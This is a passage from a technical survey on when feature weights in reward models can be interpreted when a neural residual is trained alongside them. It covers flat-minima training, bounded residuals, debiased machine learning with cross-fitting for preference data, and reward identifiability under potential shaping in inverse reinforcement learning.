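In another dataset, with 40,849 records on whether a patient had a stroke, even freezing the weights did not fix how they should be interpreted. The best predictions needed limits of about 13 to 15, far above 1. For a more interpretable model, Splittgerber and colleagues froze the weights during training and orthogonalized afterwards. The weight on having ever been married rose from 0.87 in the plain logistic regression to 1.60, and the weight on heart disease from 1.13 to 1.64. Because the weights were frozen, these changes come from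 linear trends that the network had learned on top of them. Some increase is expected, because a logistic regression that misses part of the outcome's causes gives weights that are too small.

### Flat minima

A training method can favour solutions in which the network does not need precise tuning, instead of limiting the network's output or slope. In *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, Takeishi starts from the idea that a wrong scientific parameter can fit the data only if the network compensates in a very specific way, so small changes to the network would ruin the fit. With the right parameter, the network's task is simpler and small changes worsen the fit less.

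The method builds on sharpness-aware minimisation. At each training step it

1. finds the small change to the network's parameters that increases the error most,
2. calculates the gradient of the error at that worse point, and
3. returns to the original point and takes a step using that gradient.

Takeishi changes only the network's parameters in the first step, because the scientific parameters should be sharply determined and there is no reason to look for values at which the error is insensitive to them. In one version of the method, also changing the scientific parameter in this step raised its error on a pendulum task from 0.0037 to 0.037.

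Three of the tasks use a sum of a scientific model and a network, like the reward models here. The table gives the error in the scientific parameters, in thousandths.

| Simulated system | Penalty on network parameters | Penalty on network output | Flat minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with friction | 2.55 | 0.37 | 4.00 |
| Reaction and diffusion of two chemicals | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Duffing oscillator (a spring with a cubic force) | 134 | 187 | 13 |

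Each method performs best on some problem, but the flat-minima method leads by a wide margin on the oscillator, a result Takeishi calls interesting. Correlation probably explains why the output penalty did so badly there. The oscillator's scientific model contains a force proportional to the displacement, and the missing part includes a force proportional to its cube. Because the two are strongly correlated, making the residual as small as possible shifts much of the cubic force into the linear parameter, just as it shifts coverage into the weight on length. On the pendulum, the missing friction is almost uncorrelated with gravity.

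On the pendulum, the output penalty reduced parameter error but made predictions worse. The penalized model had a prediction error of 0.43, compared with 0.09 for a model without a penalty, whose parameter error was more than fifty times as large.

In three further tasks, the network transforms the scientific model's output instead of adding to it. Seeking flat minima gave more accurate parameters than either penalty on these tasks. On pressure data from a real wind tunnel, for example, the parameter error was 0.02 with flat minima, 0.04 with a penalty designed for that kind of model, and 0.70 with the penalty on network parameters. The method is intended mainly for such models, because it doesn't require a new penalty for each one.

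Takeishi also derives a condition under which the underlying principle would identify the right parameter. For every wrong value, the extra complexity the network needs must outweigh the improvement in fit it achieves by compensating. No general argument guarantees that this condition holds, and Takeishi stresses that the method may not find the correct value without specific assumptions about how the data arose. In the worked example, a network that receives length and coverage as separate inputs may have a simpler function to learn at a weight of 0.5, while one that receives z − 0.8a may have a simpler function to learn at 1.3.

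### A learned driving feature

Reward-learning studies use the same devices, usually to improve predictions. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) added one learned feature to four hand-coded ones in a driving simulator. The hand-coded features covered staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding the other car. A small network computed the learned feature from the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance to the other car, and a tanh function kept the network's output between −1 and 1.

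Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of trajectories chosen based on their earlier answers, then 75 pairs that were the same for everyone. Katz and colleagues first estimated the weights on the hand-coded features without the network. They then trained the network from random values on 70 of each driver's first 100 answers. During this training, they started the hand-coded weights at the earlier estimates and updated them only once every 20 passes through the data. On the 75 common pairs, accuracy rose by between 2% and 21% for all but one driver, whose answers the hand-coded features had already predicted best.

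The learned feature overlapped heavily with the hand-coded ones. For the first driver, it peaked when the car pointed straight down the road and fell when the car came close to the other car or left the road. For some drivers it favoured turning right, and the weight on the hand-coded heading feature was high enough to cancel this. Someone who read only the heading weight for such a driver would overestimate how much the whole reward favours driving straight.

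The tanh function does not prevent this, because the learned feature has its own fitted weight. If that weight is v, the residual can range from −v to v. The hand-coded features average at most 1 in size over a trajectory, so by the bound above, two equally good weights on one of them can differ by as much as 2v, or more if the feature doesn't use its full range. A hand-coded weight smaller than 2v may therefore not even have a determined sign. (Katz and colleagues required the weights to be non-negative, which fixes the sign by assumption.)

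The choice of trajectories probably made the overlap worse. Katz and colleagues wanted realistic driving, so every trajectory they showed was at least locally optimal for some set of weights on the four hand-coded features. The cars' positions, speeds and headings therefore varied together in ways those features allow, which leaves less independent variation for separating the features' effects from the network's.

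Nobody knows the drivers' true weights, and Katz and colleagues did not try to recover them. They measured accuracy and looked at the trajectories that each fitted reward favoured. The trajectories were almost identical for nearly all the drivers when the reward used only hand-coded features, but differed once the learned feature was added. These differences reflect the complete reward, with hand-coded and learned features combined. Comparing two drivers' heading weights would be much less informative, since each driver's network may account for a different share of the effect of heading.

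### A residual that can overturn its prior

Cao and colleagues keep the interpretable reward fixed while a bounded network learns to correct it. They assume that the true reward is normally distributed around the interpretable one, so the most probable correction minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, the squared output of the network. In practice, they replace this penalty with a tanh function that keeps the correction between −1 and 1. Unlike the penalty, the tanh function does not discourage corrections within these limits.

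Cao and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms that pressed buttons, opened or unlocked doors and swept objects into a hole, and on two simulated walking robots. A program with access to the true reward supplied most of the preferences. The priors helped most when feedback was scarce or unreliable. When 10% of the preferences in the button task were wrong, adding a hand-written prior to a standard method raised its success rate from 16% to 99%. They then moved policies from simulation to a real arm. On the hardest task, picking up a block and carrying it to a target, the policy trained with a prior succeeded in 95% of trials and the one trained without a prior succeeded in none.

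Further tests on the button and door-unlocking tasks varied the prior. Training on the prior alone reached at most 60% success, even when the prior pointed in the right direction. A prior of zero slowed learning at first, and a random one did little harm. With the hand-written prior multiplied by −1, training on the prior alone failed, but adding the residual still gave 100% success, because the network learned that low prior values go with preferred behaviour.

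The limits on the network's output could not have prevented this. If a prior p stays between −0.5 and 0.5, the network can turn the reversed prior −p back into p by adding 2p, which is within its limits. The hand-written priors for the robot arms were distances of about 0.01 to 1, so the network had enough room to reverse many of them. Cao and colleagues wanted the network to have this room, and they rescale any prior with a much larger spread so that the network can still correct it. The prior becomes a weaker guide to the final reward as the residual corrects bad priors more reliably.

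The study does not test weight recovery, because the weights in the prior are fixed. But the limit on the residual determines how much it could change the prior's ranking, which matters if the prior is used to describe the robot's goals. If the residual lies between −B and B, the complete reward ranks two moments of behaviour in the same order as the prior whenever their prior values differ by more than 2B. With a prior that runs from −1 to 0 and a limit of 1, no two values differ by more than 2, so no pair's order is guaranteed. A limit of 0.1 would guarantee the order of every pair whose prior values differ by more than 0.2, but a residual that small could not have corrected the reversed prior.

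## Estimating the weights so that errors in the residual cancel

If the residual receives coverage but not length, the data identify the partial weight on length, but a fitted model can still estimate it incorrectly. In the worked example, a penalty that shrinks the residual from z to 0.9z raises the estimated weight from 0.5 to 0.58. Some shrinkage is hard to avoid, because an unrestrained network fits the noise. Debiased machine learning, also known as double machine learning, leaves the shrinkage in place and estimates the weight from a different equation, in which errors in the residual mostly cancel. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) sets out the general method.

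The method treats the residual as a nuisance function, which the analyst has to estimate to get the weight but is not otherwise interested in. It adds a second nuisance function, which predicts the feature from the residual's inputs Z.

### Regressing leftovers on leftovers

For one feature a and a score r, the procedure has four steps.

1. Divide the answers at random into, say, five parts.
2. Set one part aside. On the other four, train one model to predict r from Z and another to predict a from Z.
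3. In the part set aside, subtract each prediction from the actual value.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn, then regress the leftover scores on the leftover features. The slope is the weight.

In the worked example, where a = 0.8z + e and r = 0.5a + z, the best prediction of length from coverage is 0.8z and the best prediction of the score from coverage is 1.4z. The leftovers are e and 0.5e, so regressing the second on the first gives a slope of 0.5. With several features, each one gets its own prediction model and the last step becomes a multiple regression.

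Both models in step 2 solve ordinary prediction problems, so they can be random forests, boosted trees or neural networks. Neither has to separate the effect of length from that of coverage. If both predictions are linear and use all the data, the result is the same as from regressing r on a and Z together (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*).

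The slope remains meaningful even if the reward is not partially linear, because it still estimates the ratio of conditional covariance to conditional variance that defined the partial weight. *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* (2024) likewise notes that the coefficient keeps its interpretation when the effects of the feature and the other variables don't simply add.

### Why the errors cancel

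Another version of the estimator, also from Chernozhukov and colleagues, makes the cancellation easier to see. It takes an estimate ĝ of the residual and a prediction m̂ of the feature, and computes

θ̂ = Σ (a − m̂(Z))(r − ĝ(Z)) / Σ (a − m̂(Z))a.

The plain fit regresses r − ĝ(Z) on a, and its formula is the same except that a replaces a − m̂(Z). Econometricians would call a − m̂(Z) an instrument, a variable that isolates the part of the feature's variation that is safe to use.

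| Estimated residual | Prediction of length | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9z | none (plain fit) | 0.58 |
| 0.9z | 0.8z (correct) | 0.5 |
| 0.9z | 0.72z (10% too small) | 0.519 |
| z (correct) | 0.72z (10% too small) | 0.5 |

In the second row, the residual misses 0.1z of the reward. The instrument is a − 0.8z = e, which has no correlation with z, so the missing part has no effect. In the third row, the instrument is 0.08z + e and picks up a little of it. The error in the weight is

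0.1 × 0.08 / 0.424 = 0.019,

where 0.1 and 0.08 are the errors in the two nuisance functions and 0.424 is the covariance between the instrument and length. If either function is exactly right, the product is zero and so is the error.

The same argument works for any nuisance functions. The plain fit solves E[(r − θa − g(Z))a] = 0. If we replace g by g + t·h(Z), where t is a small number and h is any function, the left-hand side changes by −t·E[h(Z)a]. This is generally not zero, so an error in the residual leads to a proportional error in the weight. The debiased estimator instead solves

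E[(r − θa − g(Z))(a − m(Z))] = 0, where m(Z) = E[a | Z].

Now the same replacement changes the left-hand side by −t·E[h(Z)(a − m(Z))], which is zero because a − m(Z) averages zero at every value of Z. Replacing m by m + t·k(Z) changes it by −t·E[(r − θa − g(Z))k(Z)], which is also zero because subtracting θa and g(Z) from the reward leaves only noise. If both functions are wrong, the left-hand side changes by t²·E[h(Z)k(Z)], the average product of the two errors. An estimating equation has Neyman orthogonality if small errors in its nuisance functions have no first-order effect on it. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1959.

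### How accurate the predictions must be

Even with perfect nuisance functions, the weight's random error shrinks like n^(−1/2), where n is the number of answers. For a confidence interval to be valid, the product of the two nuisance errors has to shrink faster than that. It does if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), and a faster rate for one can offset a slower rate for the other. In the plain fit, the error in the residual alone would have to shrink faster than n^(−1/2), which flexible methods generally cannot achieve.

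Suppose the scores in the example contain noise with variance 1 and the estimates of both nuisance functions stay 10% off however much data there is. With 10,000 answers, the debiased weight has a standard error of about 0.014 and a bias of 0.019, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true weight only about three quarters of the time. The plain fit does far worse, with a bias of 0.08 and a standard error of 0.01.

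Ahrens and colleagues warn that it is hard to know whether the required rates hold. Theorems guarantee these rates for neural networks if the true function is smooth or has a simple structure, but many of these theorems do not cover standard software with default settings. For a completely general function of many variables, no known method reaches n^(−1/4).

The version that regresses leftovers on leftovers depends more on how accurately the feature is predicted, because the error in that prediction also enters squared. When the score is predicted perfectly but length is predicted as 0.72z, the slope is 0.491 instead of 0.5.

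Chernozhukov and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation that used random forests for the nuisance functions. Although the true residual was a very smooth function of a few variables and should have been easy to learn, the plain estimates were badly biased. The debiased estimates were centred on the true weight and closely followed the predicted normal distribution.

### Cross-fitting

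The calculations above treat the errors in ĝ as functions of Z alone. A network trained on an answer may also have memorised part of its score, which depends on the answer's length and the noise in its rating. Suppose that for every training answer the network adds 5% of r − g(Z) to the true residual. This error averages only about 0.06 in the example with noise of variance 1, but it includes 5% of the length effect, so the estimated weight falls from 0.5 to 0.475 even if the prediction of length is perfect. Chernozhukov and colleagues use a similar example, in which the residual's error shrinks almost as fast as n^(−1/2) and the bias in the weight still grows relative to its standard error.

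Cross-fitting, as in the four steps above, prevents this by estimating the nuisance functions on one part of the data and the weight on another, then swapping the parts so that every answer contributes to the estimate. Whatever the network memorised comes from other answers and has no systematic relation to the ones that determine the weight. The random split adds some variation, which an analyst can measure by repeating the procedure with different splits.

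### From scores to choices

Preference data record choices instead of scores. Start with a single yes-or-no outcome Y, such as whether a rater accepts an answer, and suppose that

P(Y = 1 | a, Z) = σ(θa + g(Z)).

Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2020), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Logistic Partially Linear Model*, estimate θ by solving

Σ ψ(Z) · (Y e^(−θa) − (1 − Y) e^(g(Z))) · (a − m(Z)) = 0.

They build on an equation that Tan proposed in 2019 for nuisance functions with only a few parameters.

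The middle factor compares acceptances with rejections. Under the model, the odds of acceptance are e^(θa + g(Z)). Multiplying acceptances by e^(−θa) removes the effect of length from these odds and leaves e^(g(Z)), the same quantity that multiplies rejections. At the true weight and residual, the two terms are therefore equal on average for every a and Z.

The last factor is again the feature minus a prediction of it, but now m(Z) is the average feature among rejected answers (Y = 0). An error in g affects the equation only through the term (1 − Y)e^(g(Z)), which is zero whenever Y = 1, so the error cancels only if a − m(Z) averages zero among rejected answers. If raters like length, rejected answers are shorter than accepted ones, so subtracting the overall average of a would not give an average of zero.

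For example, suppose all answers have the same coverage, half are 0.6 longer than average and half are 0.6 shorter, with θ = 0.5 and g = 0. Raters accept 57% of the long answers and 43% of the short ones, so the rejected answers are on average 0.09 shorter than the overall average. If the estimated residual is too high by 0.1, the estimated weight is 0.526 when m is the average length of all the answers, whereas it is exactly 0.5 when m is the average length of the rejected answers.

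The first factor, ψ(Z), affects only the precision of the estimate. *A Note on Debiased/Double Machine Learning Logistic Partially Linear Model* (Liu, 2020) leaves it out to simplify the analysis. The later paper sets it to σ(−g(Z)), which changes the multiplier on rejections from e^(g(Z)) to σ(g(Z)). Since σ never exceeds 1, a few rejected answers with a very high residual can't dominate the sum.

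### Full model refitting

With scores, the average of r given Z is θm(Z) + g(Z), so subtracting θ times the predicted feature leaves the residual. With choices, the average of Y given Z is an average of logistic functions, and no such subtraction recovers g. Most learning methods predict averages and cannot isolate the part of the log-odds that comes from Z. A neural network can isolate it if the last layer adds θa to a function of Z before applying σ. The combined reward model is already such a network, so its residual can serve as ĝ if the model is trained without the data used to estimate the weight.

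For other methods, Liu and colleagues propose "full model refitting".

1. Train a classifier to predict Y from a and Z together, and convert its probabilities to log-odds.
2. Train a model to predict a from Z, using all outcomes.
3. Regress the log-odds on the leftover feature from step 2, which gives a preliminary weight.
4. Train a model to predict the log-odds from Z alone, then subtract the preliminary weight times the predicted feature. The result is ĝ(Z).

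Subtracting the preliminary weight times the actual feature from the log-odds in step 1 would leave a result that still depends on the feature, because the classifier and the preliminary weight both contain errors. Neyman orthogonality covers only errors that depend on Z, so it would not cover the errors from this simpler method. Each step also needs its own cross-fitting inside the outer cross-fitting. With five folds at both levels, the procedure trains 60 models, which is easy with boosted trees but takes a lot of compute with a large language model.

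Liu and colleagues tested this procedure on simulated data with 20 background variables, a complicated nonlinear residual and a true weight of 1. They repeated each setting 300 times with boosted trees, random forests, support vector machines and small neural networks. With 1,000 cases, the average bias was between 0.015 and 0.048, and 92% to 95% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true weight. With 2,000 cases, the bias was between 0.035 and 0.049, and coverage was between 92% and 94%. The intervals work well at these sizes, but the bias did not shrink when the number of cases doubled. If it stayed the same in a much larger dataset, the intervals would become too narrow to contain the true weight as often as they should. Liu and colleagues also didn't run the simulation without the bias correction, so the results don't show how much it helped.

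A second simulation used 200 background variables and linear formulas for the nuisance functions. Both formulas were right in the first setting, only the feature's formula in the second, and only the residual's in the third. With a true weight of 0.5 and 2,000 cases, the bias was between 0.012 and 0.020 in all three settings, as expected from an equation that needs only one of its nuisance functions to be right.

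The estimate can still depend on the learning method. When Liu and colleagues estimated how free emergency contraception affected early fetal deaths in Chile, four methods gave log-odds ratios from −0.14 to −0.21. The 95% interval excluded zero with three of them but included it with neural networks. Ahrens and colleagues found even larger differences in data on an online job platform, where the feature is a task's pay, the outcome is how long the task takes to fill, and Z includes the text of the task description. Reasonable methods led to qualitatively different conclusions. A reward model that uses text in Z is likely to have the same problem, so an analyst should report the weight from several learning methods, along with how well each method predicted the feature and the outcome.

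### Pairs, prompts and annotators

To apply the logistic equation to comparisons, let Y = 1 if the first answer in a pair wins. The feature becomes the difference Δa, and the residual becomes Δg, a function of both answers' properties Z and Z′. The residual must be antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the answers reverses its sign. An analyst can ensure this by evaluating any fitted function in both orders and taking half the difference. Δg need not be a difference between two scores, so the estimate of the weight remains valid even if the preferences captured by the residual are circular.

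When Y = 0, the first answer in the pair lost. If the order within pairs is random, we can put the loser first in every pair and use all the pairs to predict the loser's length minus the winner's from the properties of both answers. This prediction is not antisymmetric. In the worked example, the loser is about 0.17 shorter on average even when the two answers have equal coverage. A model of the form h(Z) − h(Z′) suits the check for conditional variation, but here it would predict zero for such pairs, and the errors would no longer cancel.

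Cross-fitting assumes that the folds are independent. Two comparisons of answers to the same prompt often share an answer, and one annotator's ratings all reflect that person's tastes. If such comparisons fall into different folds, the network can memorise something in one comparison that also affects the other. Ahrens and colleagues handle repeated observations of a person by treating them as one unit. For preference data, this means keeping all comparisons for a prompt, or all those from an annotator, in one fold and calculating standard errors from the same groups.

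When every annotator rates many prompts and every prompt has many annotators, grouping the folds by prompt or by annotator still splits the other across folds. An analyst can instead divide both prompts and annotators into five groups and, for each of the 25 combinations of a prompt group and an annotator group, train a model only on pairs whose prompt and annotator are both outside those groups. Each model then uses 64% of the data.

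### A direct comparison on carbon fluxes

Few studies compare a debiased weight with the weight from an interpretable term and a network trained together. Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Hybrid Modeling with Double Machine Learning*, do so for the carbon dioxide that an ecosystem releases through respiration. Their model multiplies a base rate by Q10^((T − T_ref)/10), where T is air temperature and T_ref is a reference temperature. The parameter Q10 is the factor by which respiration grows when the air warms by 10 °C. Taking logarithms gives

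log(respiration) = log(Q10) · (T − T_ref)/10 + log(base rate).

This has the same form as the reward models, with log(Q10) as the weight, temperature as the feature and the log of the base rate as the residual.

Cohrs and colleagues simulated respiration from temperatures measured at a site in Austria, with a true Q10 of 1.5 and a base rate that varied with the seasons. They drew 100 datasets at each of several sample sizes. When the network for the base rate also received temperature, training Q10 and the network together gave average Q10 estimates between 2.1 and 2.3 at every sample size. On the log scale, the weight was 0.74 to 0.83 instead of the true 0.41. The estimates varied widely, and more data hardly narrowed their range. They warn that someone could mistake this range for real statistical uncertainty, although it comes from the starting value of Q10, the network's design and the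 first steps of training.

When the network did not receive temperature, the estimates from both methods approached 1.5 as the data increased. The debiased estimates converged noticeably faster and had less bias in small samples, and those based on random forests had very little bias at any sample size.

The gap widened when Cohrs and colleagues added dropout, a regularization technique that randomly disconnects parts of a network during training. Joint training then substantially overestimated Q10 in small samples and came close to 1.5 only in the largest ones. The debiased estimates stayed about as accurate as before, and their bias in small samples fell. Weight decay, a penalty on the network's parameters, produced a similar pattern. When the network received temperature as an input, however, dropout moved the jointly trained estimates closer to the truth. Regularization can therefore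 improve the jointly trained estimate of a weight when the data leave that weight undetermined, but worsen it when the data already determine the weight.

These results agree with the theory, but the two methods differ in more than the estimating equation. The debiased method works with logarithms, while the jointly trained model fits respiration itself, so part of the difference in results may come from how each treats large errors.

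On real night-time measurements from the same site, joint training gave an average Q10 of about 1.3 without temperature in the network and 2.8 with it. The debiased estimates averaged about 1.4. Cohrs and colleagues take an earlier study, which found values of 1.41 ± 0.1 across many ecosystems, as support for their method. The 2.8 is outside that range, but the jointly trained average of about 1.3 is within it, so the comparison does little to distinguish the two methods when temperature is left out of the network.

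A reward model also needs its residual, which the debiased regression does not provide. Cohrs and colleagues give two ways to compute it. The first, which takes less computation, subtracts the weight times the predicted feature from the predicted outcome. The second trains a new network to predict the outcome minus the weight times the actual feature. This network may also take the feature as input, for example to learn a nonlinear effect, because the weight is already fixed.

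### Other inference from comparisons

Several recent methods also combine pairwise comparisons with additional variables, but they estimate different quantities.

In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) apply debiased machine learning to leaderboards of language models. They estimate each model's average score over a population of prompts, such as its average win rate or Bradley–Terry score, rather than the weight of a feature. In simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 observations, nominal 95% intervals computed directly from a fitted classifier contained the true scores in 5% to 20% of runs, compared with 85% to 97% with debiasing. On about 33,000 prompts from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, the undebiased intervals had almost no width. Someone who takes a standard error directly from a fitted reward model is likely to be similarly overconfident.

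*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) estimates the coefficients of named variables along with a separate merit for each item. In sport, the items are teams and the variable might be which team plays at home. The merits act as a very flexible residual that can absorb any fixed property of an item. So if the variable is a difference between two items' attributes, such as the difference in average height between two teams, its coefficient is not identifiable. In preference data with a free merit for every answer, a weight on length would not be identifiable, but a weight on being shown first could be.

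Yan also finds that the estimated coefficients need a bias correction while the merits don't. If each pair of n items meets once, a merit depends on n − 1 comparisons but a coefficient uses all of them, roughly n²/2. The coefficient's standard error is so small that the combined errors in the merits are not negligible beside it.

Both Yan's model and the equation from Liu and colleagues assume logistic noise. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and estimates merits and coefficients with an unknown noise distribution. The method needs one continuous variable that varies widely enough to outweigh everything else in a comparison, and it fixes that variable's coefficient at 1, so the other coefficients are ratios to it. It also removes the part of the other variables that the items' merits could explain, and it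 requires some variation to remain.

### Missing variation and missing variables

Debiasing can use only the conditional variation in the data. In the worked example, suppose coverage explains 99% of the variance in length instead of 64%, and both nuisance functions are again 10% too small. The plain fit then gives a weight of 0.60 and the debiased fit gives 0.59. About half of the instrument's variance now comes from error in predicting length rather than from independent variation in length.

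If Z includes the whole text of an answer, length has no variation conditional on Z. A model that predicts length from the text will still make errors, so the regression will produce a weight and a standard error, but the weight will depend on which answers the model happened to misjudge. A small variance in the prediction errors that keeps falling as the model improves is a warning sign of this problem.

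Unmeasured influences also remain, such as accuracy in the earlier example of careful writers. Let e = 0.3q + e′, where q is accuracy with variance 1, and let the reward include an extra 0.6q. With perfect predictions from coverage, the debiased weight is

0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3/0.36 = 1.0,

twice the effect of length itself. More data would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. Ahrens and colleagues accordingly stress that the method is useful only after the analyst has defined a target and understands the assumptions that connect it to the data.

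Adding variables to Z can make the estimated weights less accurate. Cohrs and colleagues warn against controlling for a variable that the feature influences if that variable also shares an unmeasured cause with the outcome. Suppose length and a writer's skill both make an answer seem thorough, and raters also reward skill directly. Among answers that seem equally thorough, the longer ones then tend to come from less skilled writers. Including perceived thoroughness in Z would therefore make raters appear to like length less than they do.

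## Weights in rewards inferred from sequences of actions

Often the only data are records of what someone did, such as a driver's lane changes or a firm's yearly investments, with no ratings or comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from such records. People choose an action partly for its immediate reward and partly for where it leads, and the records don't show how much each contributed to the choice. Because of this ambiguity, the inferred weight on a feature can change even when the residual has no access to that feature.

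### The softmax choice model

Let s be the current state, a the action (no longer the length of an answer) and s′ the next state. The standard model gives each action a long-run value

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ_b e^(Q(s, b)),

and sets the probability of choosing it at

π(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(Q(s, b)).

V is the value of being in a state, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step counts relative to the current one. If γ is zero, the model reduces to the multinomial logit.

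Economists call this a dynamic discrete choice model. They assume that people choose optimally but have momentary tastes the analyst cannot see. Machine-learning researchers derive the same formula by giving the agent a bonus for varied behaviour (entropy). In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, Kang (2026) proves that the two versions predict identical behaviour when their noise has the same scale, so researchers cannot tell from recorded actions which is right.

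### Moving reward from one step to another

Take any function c of the state and change the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)].

Behaviour stays the same. If the value of every state rises by c, the new long-run value of an action is

r(s, a) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)] + γE[V(s′) + c(s′)] = Q(s, a) + c(s).

Adding a potential shaping term to the reward changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, which cancels in the choice probabilities. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that this is the only ambiguity left once the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the noise scale are known. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where rewards may also differ on events that never occur.

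When γ = 0, only c(s) remains, which is the same as the harmless prompt offset in comparisons. When γ is positive, the term −γE[c(s′)] depends on the action because different actions lead to different states, so it can overlap with a feature.

Suppose a driver picks the slow or the fast lane at each step and is in that lane at the next step. The only feature is 1 for picking the fast lane and 0 for picking the slow one. Its true weight is 1, the true residual is zero, and γ is 0.9. Both lanes offer the same options, so the driver picks the fast lane with probability σ(1), or about 73%.

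Suppose the reward also includes a residual that receives only the current lane. If c is zero in the slow lane and k in the fast lane, shaping adds k to the residual in the fast lane and subtracts 0.9k from the feature weight. The table shows three such rewards. Its last three columns give the predicted chance of picking the fast lane, first for this driver and then in two new situations.

| Weight on picking the fast lane | Residual in the fast lane | This driver | Next lane is random | A driver with γ = 0.5 |
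|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 73% | 52% | 65% |
| −0.8 | 2 | 73% | 31% | 55% |

In the last row, the driver dislikes picking the fast lane but enjoys being there one step later, for a total of −0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 1. The driver's record fits all three rows equally well.

The feature varies when the current lane is fixed, so it would pass the earlier check for conditional variation, but that check isn't enough for sequences of actions. The feature must also vary in a way that cannot be reproduced by a function of the current state plus the expected value of some function of the next state. Here the next lane reproduces it exactly.

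The rewards make different predictions when actions lead to different places. If traffic determines the next lane regardless of the driver's choice, only the immediate reward matters, and the predictions range from 73% to 31%. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) makes the general point that shaping that was harmless in one environment can produce the wrong behaviour in another. As the last column shows, we could tell which row is right by observing a second driver who has the same reward but cares less about the future.

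### How a purely linear reward can escape

Without the residual, the only possible weight in the lane example is 1. Any change to the reward must now be a multiple of the feature, which is zero whenever the driver picks the slow lane. The shaping term must therefore be zero for that choice, whichever lane the driver starts in. Staying in the slow lane gives c(slow) − 0.9c(slow) = 0, so c(slow) = 0. Moving from the fast lane to the slow one then gives c(fast) = 0. The shaping term is therefore always zero, so the weight cannot change.

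More generally, one person's behaviour identifies the weights of a linear reward if no nonzero combination of the features is a shaping term. This condition can fail even with a short list of features. For example, if we add a feature for currently being in the fast lane, all the rows of the table fit the behaviour again, because that feature can do what the residual did.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. They consider two experts who share a reward but face different transition probabilities or have different discount factors. A change δ in the weights leaves both experts' behaviour unchanged if, for every state and action,

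δ·φ(s, a) = c₁(s) − γ₁E₁[c₁(s′)] = c₂(s) − γ₂E₂[c₂(s′)].

These are linear equations. With |S| states and d features, the unknowns are the |S| values each of c₁ and c₂ and the d entries of δ. The weights are identifiable if the only solution is zero, which means the coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| + d. If some combination of the features is constant, the required rank is one lower and the reward is identifiable only up to a constant.

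In one example, Rolland and colleagues modeled a firm that decides how much to invest. The firm's capital and productivity each have 20 levels, giving 400 states, and it has 20 possible actions. They compared two firms, one with more volatile productivity than the other. With a completely free reward, the matrix needed a rank of 799 but had only 552. They then restricted the reward to a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, with true weights of 1, 1 and −1. The larger matrix had rank 803 (2 × 400 + 3), and they recovered the weights exactly.

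The free reward failed because the firm cannot influence its productivity, so adding any function of productivity to the reward leaves the firm's behaviour unchanged. The same problem arises whenever part of the state evolves on its own, as weather and share prices do. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing more experts never solves it.

The rank calculation assumes known transition probabilities. Estimated probabilities can make a matrix appear to have full rank when it doesn't, so Rolland and colleagues also give a safety margin for the version without features. The matrix's second-smallest singular value must exceed the estimation error multiplied by √(2|A|) and the larger discount factor, where |A| is the number of actions. With 20 actions and a larger discount factor of 0.9, the singular value must exceed 5.7 times the error.

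### Why a free residual defeats the rank condition

A residual that can take any value for each state-action pair adds 400 × 20 = 8,000 unknowns to the investment model. The columns for the three features are then weighted sums of the new columns, so the rank is at least three less than the number of unknowns. Observing more firms does not prevent this absorption. Even if data from several experts determined the whole reward function, they would not determine how to divide it between the features and the residual.

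Good predictions in a new environment don't show that the weights are right. In a simulated grid where wind pushes the agent, Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward, however many agents they observed. Yet rewards fitted to four agents, each facing a different pattern of wind, produced optimal behaviour under other patterns.

*Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Oğuz and Bray, 2026) makes it practical to fit a neural-network reward to sequences of actions by cutting the time between training updates from hours to seconds. But its proof that the estimates converge assumes that different network parameters always imply different choices. Ordinary networks violate this assumption because different parameters can produce the same output. A model that combines weighted features with a free residual would violate it for the feature weights too, because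 the residual could offset a change in those weights.

### Learning the shaping term separately

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Fu and colleagues introduced, tries to learn the shaping term instead of leaving it mixed into the reward. It gives each transition the score

f(s, s′) = R(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where R is meant to be the reward and h the shaping. A classifier uses this score to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of an artificial agent, while the agent learns to imitate the expert. Once the imitation is perfect, the best classifier can only guess, which requires f to equal log π(a | s). As Kang points out, the observed choice probabilities already contain this information. Anything further must come from the way the score splits into R and h.

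Kang sets out when that split gives the true reward, up to a constant:

- The true reward and the learned R both depend only on the state.
- Each action leads to one certain next state.
- Every state can follow some other state or itself, and the states are linked, where a link joins two states that can both follow the same state.
- Training reaches the exact optimum.

The guarantee requires all of these conditions. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the linking condition is sometimes too weak and replaces it with a condition on the rank of the transition matrix.

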